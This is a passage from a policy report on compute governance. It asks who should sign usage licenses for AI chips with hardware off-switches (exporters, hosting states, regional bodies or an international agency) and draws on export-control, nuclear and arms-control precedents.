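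If several exporters did hold votes, two precedents show how they might use them. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted Western sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994 and had 17 members by the end. A member that wanted to sell an item on the embargo list asked the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996 and now has 42 members, also keeps agreed lists, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. For some sensitive goods, a government that approves a sale another member recently refused has to notify the rest, but only after approving it.

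Suppose the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan each held a vote over licenses for the same chips. CoCom's rule would require all four to approve a license, while Wassenaar's would require only one.

| Rule for four exporters | Signatures needed to issue | Refusals needed to revoke | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity (CoCom) | 4 | 1 | The strictest exporter |
| National discretion (Wassenaar) | 1 | 4 | The most lenient exporter |

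Unanimity is much better for enforcement, and cryptography would fix a weakness in CoCom. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine used false export declarations to sell the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The other members' vetoes could not stop the sale because they never saw an honest application. A chip that needed four signatures would not start without them, even if the exporter had lied on the customs forms.

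The same strength makes unanimity worse for hosting states. A CoCom veto could only block a new sale, but a new government in any of four countries could veto a usage license and idle a data center that had been running for years. National discretion protects hosts well as long as one exporter stays friendly, but enforcement is then only as strict as the exporter most eager to please its customers makes it.

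Neither precedent would necessarily include the right states. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, doesn't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia does.

### How Washington would decide its own vote

A state's single signature also depends on a voting rule within its government. A 1995 US executive order lets the departments of State, Defense and Energy review export license applications submitted to Commerce. If the departments disagree, an operating committee considers the case, and its chair, who comes from Commerce, decides. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board, which also decides by majority vote, and then to the president. The order allows about 90 days for the whole process.

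A dispute process that takes 90 days would be awkward for usage licenses. If a license lasts a week, one dispute would outlast twelve of them, so someone would have to decide whether the chips keep running in the meantime. The 1995 order gives a reviewing department 30 days to respond and treats silence as no objection, whereas a chip that checks for licenses stops running if it doesn't receive a new one. The government could renew licenses automatically until the departments agree to stop, but that would give up much of the speed that makes usage licenses attractive. If it stopped renewing whenever a department objected, each department would have a temporary veto over foreign data centers.

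The decision may also be made outside the official process. BIS (2026) stated that the November rule on remote access was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which has a vote under the 1995 order. Faisal reports that another of the chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for some advanced chips. A foreign government trying to predict whether its licenses will continue would have to follow all of these institutions.

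### Whether the exporter would use its vote well

The exporting state has a strong case in principle for holding a vote. Its intelligence agencies can find out who is using a chip, and it can demand records from vendors and prosecute people who lie to it. It also wants to keep dangerous capabilities from its rivals, whereas a vendor mainly wants to sell to them.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows both the exporting state's power and its limits. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that Commerce began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and joined the Singapore police for on-site checks the next month. Nvidia could hardly have done this itself. But in November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained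 that Commerce had been late to restrict Megaspeed's purchases. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. With usage licenses, Commerce would have had to keep approving Megaspeed's chips throughout the delay. That might have embarrassed officials into acting sooner, or they might have just kept signing.

American policy has also changed a lot. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided all countries into three groups. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* explains that close allies were largely exempt and countries under arms embargoes already faced controls, while most American trading partners fell into a complicated middle group. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on May 12, 2025, three days before it was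 due to take effect, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025). The administration didn't formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied.

Policy toward China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration effectively stopped sales of the H20. In July it promised to allow them again, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that eased licensing for sales of the more powerful H200 to China, along with a 25% tariff on covered chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the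 chips went through the United States so that the government could collect the tariff.

In May 2026 the government issued guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and in November it restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China without giving a reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on October 25. If the 25% tariff applied to the full price, the government received about $600 million. A state that takes a quarter of each sale has some of the same conflict of interest as a vendor.

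These changes affected only future sales. Malaysia, for example, faced a planned license requirement in January 2025, none after the withdrawal, and a new one in November 2026. Malaysian data centers could keep using the chips they already had throughout. If those chips had needed American usage licenses, each policy change could have affected them too.

### The fear of being cut off

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy, objects that even allies may avoid chips with a foreign-controlled off-switch. If he is right, the exporter would gain control over the chips it sells but lose market share, and it could not govern the chips that departing customers bought elsewhere. American vendors would have to offer much better chips or lower prices to make up for the switch.

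For now many buyers have no equally good alternative, so they might complain but accept the switch. They would also have a strong reason to pay for alternatives. Morrison Foerster mentions that American partners and allies protested even against the Diffusion Rule, which could not have switched anything off. Foreign governments also have grounds to suspect that the power would serve other purposes. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* predicted that new chip restrictions might give Washington leverage in trade negotiations. A commentary from Fudan University describes a move toward a global licensing system centered on Washington, in which a country might need White House approval to train its own leading AI models. A Chinese university isn't a neutral judge, but a usage license controlled only by the exporter would come close to fitting that description.

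The November rule shows why countries other than China share the fear. It added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted qualifying companies with American headquarters, subject to reporting. In those countries, an American cloud company can get chips more easily than a local one. A government that saw the same preference in usage licenses would probably conclude that its own industry could operate only as long as the United States allowed it.

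Heim and Janet Egan have argued in a piece for CNAS that America should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. The exporter could then cut off a customer by closing their account, without any new hardware. Renters would at least know that they were renting, whereas the buyer of a licensed chip would pay the purchase price and still bear some of a renter's risk of losing access.

### Tarapur and American nuclear fuel

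Exporters have held powers over other technologies after selling them, most extensively in nuclear energy. When the United States supplies reactor fuel, it usually keeps "consent rights", which means the buyer needs American approval to send the fuel to a third country or to reprocess it. Reprocessing spent fuel extracts plutonium, which can be used in weapons. A country that needs regular deliveries also depends on the supplier to keep approving them, much as a chip's owner would depend on renewals.

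In 1963 India agreed to have American companies build two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and to rely on the United States for their enriched uranium for 30 years. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, made with plutonium from a different reactor. Congress responded in 1978 by barring nuclear exports, after a grace period, to countries that were not recognized as nuclear weapons states and refused international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, and argued that a later American law couldn't change a signed agreement.

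The dispute then led to several votes in the United States. In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission split 2–2 on a fuel shipment for Tarapur, and President Carter authorized it himself. In May 1980 the commission voted unanimously against two more shipments, and Carter overrode it. Congress could have blocked the shipments if both chambers had objected. The House did, by 298 votes to 98, but the Senate let them through by 48 to 46, a result that two senators could have reversed by switching sides.

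In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and the reactors kept running. India never accepted the inspections of all its facilities that the 1978 law required, so the American threat failed. It also strained relations and made India more determined to be self-reliant. The consent right over reprocessing worked better. The United States withheld its approval, and India stored Tarapur's spent fuel for years without extracting the plutonium.

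An exporter's vote over chips would give it more leverage than the United States had over Tarapur, because France could replace American uranium but no other country could sign for a chip that accepts only an American key. A chip with a weekly license would also stop within days, whereas India had time to negotiate because a reactor can run for many months between refuelings. A threat to withhold approval is therefore more likely to work in a particular dispute, but it gives other countries a better reason to avoid depending on the chips. Tarapur suggests that a written promise to keep renewing would reassure a hosting state only a little, because the exporter's legislature could change the conditions later.

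### Rating an exporter-only rule

If only one party approves licenses, giving the vote to the exporting state is probably the best way to prevent smuggling and misuse by foreign customers. The exporting state can investigate, has legal power over the vendor, and would no longer need a foreign court or customs office to act on its findings. The main doubts are whether it would refuse a license when trade talks or tariff revenue were at stake, and whether it could decide quickly enough.

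The rule is a weak way to enforce an agreement between states. Other governments could not tell whether the exporter had secretly licensed a chip, and the exporter would face no outside check on its own use. The June text of the Chip Security Act, for example, exempts chips inside the United States from all its requirements. If the United States promised to limit training, China would be unlikely to consider that promise verified just because BIS controlled the licenses for chips in American data centers. BIS would also have no control over Huawei's chips, since China is the exporting state for those.

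The rule rates very low on sovereignty for every hosting state other than the exporter, perhaps slightly lower than a vendor-only rule. Under either rule, the exporter's government could probably get its way, but a vendor would have a commercial reason to argue for keeping a customer's chips running. A narrow license or a generous baseline ruleset would reduce the harm from a refusal, but the hosting state would still have no vote on whether its data centers could do work that requires a license.

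## Should the hosting state hold a vote?

A hosting state could hold a sufficient vote over the chips on its territory, which would let it license them alone, or a necessary vote, which would let it block anyone else's licenses. The difference is easiest to see when the exporting state is the only other approver and the two governments disagree:

| Rule | Host signs, exporter refuses | Exporter signs, host refuses |
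|---|---|---|
| Exporter alone | Chip stops | Chip runs |
| Host alone | Chip runs | Chip stops |
| Either signature (host's vote is sufficient) | Chip runs | Chip runs |
| Both signatures (host's vote is necessary) | Chip stops | Chip stops |

A necessary vote does nothing about the fear of being cut off from abroad (the middle column). It does help in the last column, for instance if a foreign cloud company wants to use a data center in the country to train a model that the host has banned.

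But the host has other ways to deal with that second problem, because the local government can withhold the electricity, permits and staff that a data center needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats cutting the power to a known site as the last resort that stays reliable when monitoring fails. A host that accepts an exporter's veto in return for one of its own is mostly getting a power it already has. Its veto would add something only for chips the police can't reach, such as those smuggled abroad.

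### What hosting states seem to want

The main hosting states don't appear to have published positions on who should sign usage licenses, but their policies on computing suggest they worry mostly about foreign governments cutting off their access to chips. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. In January 2025 two members of the European Commission objected to the American Diffusion Rule because it restricted chip sales to some EU countries. The Commission has since planned AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips come from American vendors, Europe will have more to lose from a foreign refusal. India, whose Tarapur nuclear plant lost its American fuel supply, approved a program in March 2024 that subsidizes access to AI chips within the country for its researchers and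 startups.

The Gulf states have been more willing to accept conditions. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. This is evidence that some hosts will accept supervision in exchange for chips, but weaker evidence that they would accept an off-switch, because a government can break a reporting rule and keep using the chips, which an off-switch could prevent.

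Ansari notes that proposals to spread the power to disable chips across several independent jurisdictions are only concepts, without detailed designs. The simplest design for a host that fears being cut off is one in which it signs its own licenses.

### Licenses from the host's own government

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, describes this option. Each chip would need a license issued for that specific device and signed by the government of the country it was sold for. If smugglers took a chip from Malaysia to another country, its license would still need Malaysia's signature, which Malaysia could refuse to give.

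The approver has to know which chip sent a request. In Petrie's main off-switch design, the request is just a random number, so a government could not tell a smuggled chip's request from one sent by a chip in a university. Petrie also describes a variant that builds each request from a permanent block number and a counter. This would solve the problem as long as somebody keeps a list of which blocks are in which chip.

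Aarne and Petrie warn that such licenses would give the government substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. A ministry could let the licenses of a newspaper or an opposition party's cloud provider lapse without sending police or going to court. In principle it could already cut off their electricity, but that is more visible and usually affects the neighbors. Sovereignty in the sense used here belongs to the state, so a rule can score well on it and still leave chip users worse off.

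One alternative that is less open to this abuse is for a chip to time the replies from approved landmark servers and lock unless it is close enough to one of them. Whoever owns the servers decides where chips can run but can't single out one customer, as long as the chips don't identify themselves when they contact the servers. But the government could no longer stop a particular stolen chip that is still in the country.

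### The missing chips problem

A host that can sign alone can also cheat alone. Aarne and Petrie call one version of this the "missing chips problem". With a sufficient vote, it could work as follows:

1. A state agrees to limit AI training and registers 100,000 governed accelerators, which inspectors may visit.
2. Over the next two years it reports that 10,000 of them have been stolen, burned or lost in shipping.
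3. It moves those chips to a secret site.
4. Staff copy the chips' license requests onto a storage device and take it to the government's signing office. The chips need no internet connection, because, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes, licenses can travel by any channel.
5. The office signs, and someone carries the licenses back. The chips run, and nobody abroad has seen a request.

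The lie in step 2 is believable because chips do go missing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Starting from that estimate, Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips don't check for licenses, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many governed accelerators would go missing, but it shows how poor the records are. Aarne and Petrie point out that the excuse works only while there is a real background rate of losses. If states could account for nearly every chip, a report of 10,000 losses would be suspicious.

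Outsiders might also fail to find the site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually spot a data center of 10,000 H100s from its cooling equipment if nobody is hiding it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container that looks like any other. If a state is hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 of them.

A site of that size could exceed some proposed limits on AI training. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training used 40% of that capacity, 10,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten list training caps from four treaty proposals, and two of those caps would ban a run that large.

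Requiring a second signature stops the scheme at step 5. A foreign approver would refuse a request from a chip on the list of losses, and a license made out to a different chip wouldn't work. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying licenses to missing chips in a way that others can verify, so that a state that really has lost some can rebuild confidence. A sufficient vote therefore creates a problem for honest hosts too, because they have to convince others that they didn't sign in secret.

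### Proving that nobody signed

Showing a license proves that it was issued, but it is much harder to prove that none was issued, because signing leaves no trace on the key. A government could show inspectors its signing office and a perfect ledger even if it had signed 10,000 licenses on a laptop the night before.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses the same problem for software updates and concludes that the proof would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. Such a device could number its signatures. If it reports that it has signed 5,000 licenses and the state can produce licenses numbered 1 to 5,000, the device has signed no hidden licenses. Aarne and Petrie suggest such serial numbers to stop an approver from secretly signing two conflicting updates, though they leave the details to further research.

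This works only if no other copy of the key exists. The device would have to generate the key itself, with foreign observers present, and never release it. That conflicts with Petrie's advice to keep several backups in different places. Each backup is another device whose signatures have to be accounted for.

### What a public log could add

The web has a similar problem. Browsers trust a site because a company called a certificate authority has signed its certificate, and a careless or hacked authority can sign one for an impostor. The remedy is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can add to but nobody can edit. IETF's *RFC 9162*, an experimental specification of the system's second version, explains that the logs let the people affected by a wrongful certificate detect it, but don't prevent it from being issued. It adds that the same mechanism could log any kind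 of data.

Publishing licenses voluntarily would not help much, because a cheating state would leave out the incriminating ones. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes how browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with proof that it is in a log. If chips required the same proof for licenses, a secret license would not work.

The proof can be short. The log computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each license, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single hash at the top. To show that one license is included, the log supplies one neighboring hash per level. Even for the 3.65 trillion licenses in Petrie's five-year example, the proof would be 42 hashes, or about 1.3 kilobytes. It would suit a flexHEG's processor better than Petrie's tiny security blocks, which would need extra circuitry to check it.

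A cheating host could still keep two logs, showing the real one to the world and a private one to the missing chips. A log's basic requirements include showing everyone the same contents, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of these systems. A chip at a secret site cannot check this, because it receives only the data its owner brings in. As a solution, *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes having independent witnesses check and sign each new version of the log. A chip would then reject any log without enough witness signatures.

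Foreign witnesses would bring back part of the problem that the host's vote was meant to solve, because if a chip needs their signatures, they can stop it by refusing to sign. This power is weaker than an ordinary veto if all states use the same log, because a witness that refuses to sign a new version holds up everyone's licenses, including its own country's. For this to hold, the log's operator would have to be unable to leave out one country's entries, which might require several operators.

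If this worked, the host's vote could be enough on its own to approve a license, but every vote would be public. The host could keep its chips running even if other states objected, but they would see every license and could respond with sanctions or by abandoning the agreement themselves. Hosts would have to reveal how many chips they run and when, which their armed forces would probably dislike.

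### The Thor missiles

Britain once shared control of weapons on its own soil that were much more dangerous than AI chips. Between 1958 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor nuclear missiles from bases in England. The two governments had agreed to decide jointly on any launch. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead, which remained in American custody.

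The arrangement for Thor missiles was a two-of-two rule, so the host's vote was necessary. It addressed Britain's reasonable fear that the United States might start a nuclear war from English bases without asking. Britain could not fire an armed Thor alone, but it also had its own bombers and nuclear weapons, which it could use without another country's approval.

The Thor missile precedent shows that a host and a supplier can share control through hardware for years. It is much less helpful as a model for chips, because both governments wanted the missiles to stay on the ground on nearly every day of their deployment, and neither lost anything by refusing to turn its key. A chip that doesn't run costs its owner money every hour, so the rule that reassured Britain would expose a host to pressure at every renewal. Americans also guarded Thor's warheads on site, whereas a hosting state would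 have its chips to itself and could try to break the lock.

### Regional attestation authorities

A small state might prefer to share control with its neighbors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes regional attestation authorities under existing bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN in Southeast Asia or Mercosur in South America. These authorities would check chips' signed reports of compliance, handle disputes and adapt standards to local rules. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, doesn't want rich countries to be the only ones verifying compliance.

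The complaint behind this is well founded. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions offering AI chips in only 30 countries. According to Epoch AI's data, the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China has about 15%. Letting every host license its own chips would leave two governments in control of around 90% of that computing power.

As proposed, the regional authorities wouldn't change who decides on licenses, because Gomes doesn't say that they would issue them. An African authority could attest that a data center in Kenya had kept every rule, and a foreign approver could still refuse to renew its license. The attestation would give Kenya better evidence for a complaint, but Kenya still couldn't vote on the renewal.

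If the regional authority's signature were instead sufficient for chips in its region, a government that wanted to run missing chips would have to deceive or recruit its neighbors, which is harder than instructing its own signing office. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, offer some precedent for neighbors checking each other seriously. They have run a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities since 1991.

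But members of a regional body can also be enemies. Thailand and Cambodia both belong to ASEAN, and they fought across their border in 2025. If the authority decided by consensus, as ASEAN usually does, Cambodia could have switched off Thailand's data centers. A majority rule would avoid this, but then a member could be outvoted in its own region instead of in Washington. Coverage would also be uneven, since India belongs to none of the three bodies and South Asia's regional association has not held a summit since 2014.

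Regional authorities would only partly answer the complaint that rich states would decide. They would give poorer countries a say over chips in their own regions, but none over the American and Chinese clusters that could do the most damage. To influence those clusters, poorer countries would need a vote on licenses outside their regions.

Gomes also wants several parties to authorize any license revocation, and compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons that open only when more than one person agrees. Like the Thor comparison, this one fails because an expiring license lapses without anyone's authorization. Revocation would need everyone's agreement only if any one party could renew the license, and that rule would bring back the problem of missing chips.

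### Protecting the host with a baseline ruleset

A host could also give up the sufficient vote and instead make most of its computing independent of any vote. With a baseline ruleset, a chip whose license lapsed would fall back to the computations the ruleset always allows, so hospitals and banks could keep using their chips while the governments argued about large training runs.

The arithmetic favors the version based on cluster size. On the assumptions used above, 100 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A baseline that always allowed clusters of that size would cover many hospitals and universities and be of little use for training a leading model. The other version relies on a list of approved programs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if authorities approved the most popular AI models and other common workloads, most chips that only run finished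 models could work without a license. Only developers would normally have to apply for one.

Both versions are hard to build. To enforce a size limit, a chip has to identify which other chips it is working with and verify that the connection out of the group is too slow for the group to join a larger one. Slow connections are becoming less of an obstacle to training. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, including one project whose machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. An owner with 100 permitted clusters might be able to combine them this way, with some loss of speed. A tighter limit on the connection would make that harder but could also slow ordinary online services.

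A different weakness of the approved list is that someone has to approve the programs. If each state can approve its own programs, it can approve a forbidden training run, which in effect gives it a sufficient vote again. If approval takes several states, the host's protection depends on how permissive they were when they wrote the list. Approvals are also permanent, though people may discover how to misuse a model only long after its release.

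*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a simpler baseline, a reduced speed that nobody can take away. The chip doesn't need to recognize clusters or programs, but the limit slows a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory. The speed is also hard to choose, because refusing a license achieves little if it is too high, and the host has almost no protection if it is too low. With any of these baselines, owners could keep a loophole open by refusing updates.

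Aarne and Petrie expect baseline rulesets to be very hard to implement in early flexHEGs and think designers might have to add them later. In that case, hosts would be asked to accept foreign votes before the protection was ready. They also doubt that a baseline would satisfy the major states, which would not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

### Rating the two host votes

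A sufficient vote rates very high on sovereignty. The host would still depend on foreigners for new chips and firmware, but nobody else could disable the chips it already had by refusing to license them. Its verification strength is very low for an agreement between states, because the host can secretly license missing chips. It works better against ordinary theft, because a government has good reason to refuse licenses for chips stolen from its own companies. Compulsory logging with independent witnesses, if someone can build it, could raise verification strength to moderate by making secret violations difficult. The host could still violate the agreement openly.

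Giving the host a necessary vote does not weaken verification, because the other approvers can still refuse a license, and the host may know about thefts they have missed. The strength of the whole arrangement depends on who the other approvers are. A necessary vote rates low on sovereignty, only slightly better than no vote, because the host cannot use it to keep chips running if the others refuse. A working baseline ruleset would raise that rating to moderate for a country that mainly uses AI, but not for one that wants to train leading models of its own.

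## Should an international agency hold a vote?

A vendor, exporter or host that approves licenses has its own reasons for wanting particular chips to run or stop. An international agency would have no chips to sell or data centers of its own. It could also give poorer countries a say over the American and Chinese clusters, which regional authorities could not do. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Gomes wants a multilateral body with a similar role for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had expressed support for the idea.

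An agency could decide its vote by applying agreed criteria or by polling a board. In a criteria-based agency, members agree in advance on what a license requires, and officials sign whenever an applicant meets those requirements. In a board-based agency, representatives of member states vote on each application, or on a class of applications such as every data center in one country. A board could therefore refuse a license to an operator that meets all the published criteria, which a criteria-based agency would not do.

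A board could not vote on every renewal. With about 20 million AI chips in the world and a weekly license for each, it would face about a billion applications a year. For comparison, the IAEA's board usually meets five times a year. Officials would therefore handle routine renewals even in a board-run agency. It matters a lot whether, when the board hasn't voted, they keep signing until it tells them to stop or sign only what it has approved.

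### What the AI proposals specify

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any state not found to comply with the agency's standards. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date so quickly that states can't stockpile them. The agency's standards would therefore affect which states get new chips, but the agency wouldn't switch off chips they already have.

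Belfield describes chips that need a continuing signed certificate from a "counterparty", and training runs that several parties must approve, which is "akin to distributing a veto". But the proposal doesn't identify the counterparty or specify a voting rule for the agency.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) comes closer to giving an agency a licensing role. Under its "pause button", a central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, would set computing quotas and issue licenses. Approval could be automatic in normal conditions, which makes this mostly a criteria-based design. The authority could refuse to renew a license in "high-risk contexts", for example if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country or if new export controls applied to it. The export-control ground would give the exporting state influence again,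 since a change in American rules could give the treaty body a reason to stop chips in Malaysia. The licensing plan includes no voting rule for deciding what counts as high-risk, which is probably the decision governments would fight over most.

The most detailed rules come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, with specific exceptions. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would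 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The draft also allows for "remote deactivation capabilities" that would let the council disable chips if it can't verify compliance. One government can stop a training run by withholding approval, but both have to agree to disable a chip, so China could protect a Chinese data center and the United States an American one.

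That protection depends on the hardware. "Remote deactivation" seems to mean a stop command, which the council would have to agree to send, so either government could block it. If the chips used expiring licenses instead, the same consensus rule would presumably apply to renewals, and either government could idle the other's data centers by withholding its agreement.

Other countries would need approval from both powers' inspectors for medium-sized training runs but would have no vote themselves. The council could invite them to its debates or add them as members. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation.

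### Who has to win the vote

Arms-control treaties have more varied voting rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of cheating. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to do so. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision.

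The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 puts the burden on the accuser. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve it within 96 hours. (The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tried this in practice.)

Suppose half of a council's members want an inspection, a quarter oppose it and a quarter abstain. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead, because blocking it takes three-quarters of the members. Under the test ban rule it doesn't, because approving it takes 30 of the 51 members, which is more than half. The same opinions lead to opposite results, and an abstention helps whichever side doesn't have to win the vote.

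The test ban treaty also changes the voting rule once an inspection is under way. The inspectors must submit a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all the council's members (at least 26) votes within 72 hours to end it. An agency could treat usage licenses similarly. A new data center might need a favorable vote to get its first license, which officials would then renew until a majority voted to stop. This would let the board look closely at a project before anyone spends billions of dollars on it, and give the owner some security afterwards.

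The IAEA's board has 35 members and decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting, so abstentions don't count. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority. Three of the board's votes on Iran's nuclear program show how much the voting rule matters. In September 2005 the board found Iran in noncompliance with its inspection agreement, in February 2006 it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and in June 2025 it again found Iran in breach. In the table, a vote for each resolution is counted as if it were a vote to stop renewing a country's chip licenses. The 21-vote rules use the same proportion as the test ban treaty, and the 27-vote rule uses the same proportion as the chemical weapons treaty.

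| IAEA vote on Iran | For, against, abstaining | Majority of votes cast needed to stop | 21 of 35 needed to stop | 27 of 35 needed to stop | 21 of 35 needed to renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | Chips stop | Chips stop | Chips run | Chips stop |
| February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | Chips stop | Chips stop | Chips stop | Chips stop |
| June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Chips stop | Chips run | Chips run | Chips stop |

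In the last column, the chips stop every time because renewal would have received at most 16 votes, even if everyone who didn't support the resolution had voted to renew. In June 2025, the two 21-vote rules would have given opposite results, though governments might have voted differently with data centers at stake.

Applying the chemical weapons rule to licenses would also help cheats. The rule works against them now because it makes inspections hard to stop, but it would make licenses just as hard to refuse. If refusing a license took a three-quarters vote, a state would need only 11 supporters on a council of 41 to keep its chips running.

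### Baruch and the great-power veto

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US plan for international control of atomic energy. Baruch wanted a new authority to run or supervise all dangerous nuclear work, with swift punishment for violations. The five permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

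The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan that December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets expected an American-led majority to outvote them and objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place.

Expiring licenses could use hardware to achieve what Baruch wanted to achieve by law. If a violator's chips need the agency's signature to keep running, the agency can stop them by withholding it, without asking the Security Council for sanctions. But a great power that expects to lose votes still has the same reason not to join. Scher and colleagues instead give both great powers a veto, which makes it easier for the two powers to join but harder to punish either one.

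### The fuel bank

The IAEA also owns a fuel bank that releases uranium when set criteria are met. The bank, in Kazakhstan, holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large power reactor. It exists for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons, so that they don't feel they need their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for weapons.

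The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to 0, with six abstentions, along with a model contract for buyers. Its director general can therefore release fuel without a new vote if the country meets these conditions:

1. It has lost its supply for a nuclear power plant and can't replace it on the market or through another government.
2. It has an agreement in force that opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection.
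3. The agency's latest inspection report found no diversion of declared material.
4. The board is not considering any unresolved issue about inspections in that country.

The buyer pays the market price in advance.

The list is short enough for a government to know in advance whether it qualifies. India, for example, doesn't meet the second condition, so the bank would not have helped it with Tarapur. The last condition is a weakness, because the board can disqualify a country just by keeping an issue open. An agency that adopts criteria to avoid political votes should base them on inspectors' findings, not on the board's agenda.

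The bank is only modest evidence that release by criteria works. The first fuel didn't arrive until October 2019, almost nine years after the board's vote, and no country drew on the bank in its first five years. The bank is also a last resort, so a country it turned away could keep looking for another seller. If an agency were the only approver of usage licenses, a chip it refused to license couldn't be licensed elsewhere.

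For chips, the criteria might be that the chip is on an international register, that inspectors have recently found its seals intact, and that the operator hasn't exceeded a training limit. Software could check most of this and sign within seconds. Officials would still have to decide whether a broken seal was an accident, and somebody would have to update the training limit as AI methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly. A state that lost a dispute over a license could argue for a different limit when the panel met, so some of the political disputes would be about the limit instead of individual licenses.

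Criteria of this kind also require less of the hardware. Ansari argues that chips should be designed to show evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do, because making them completely tamper-proof is unrealistic. If licenses expire, an inspector who finds a broken seal can report it before the next renewal, but only for chips that inspectors can visit.

### The case for an agency

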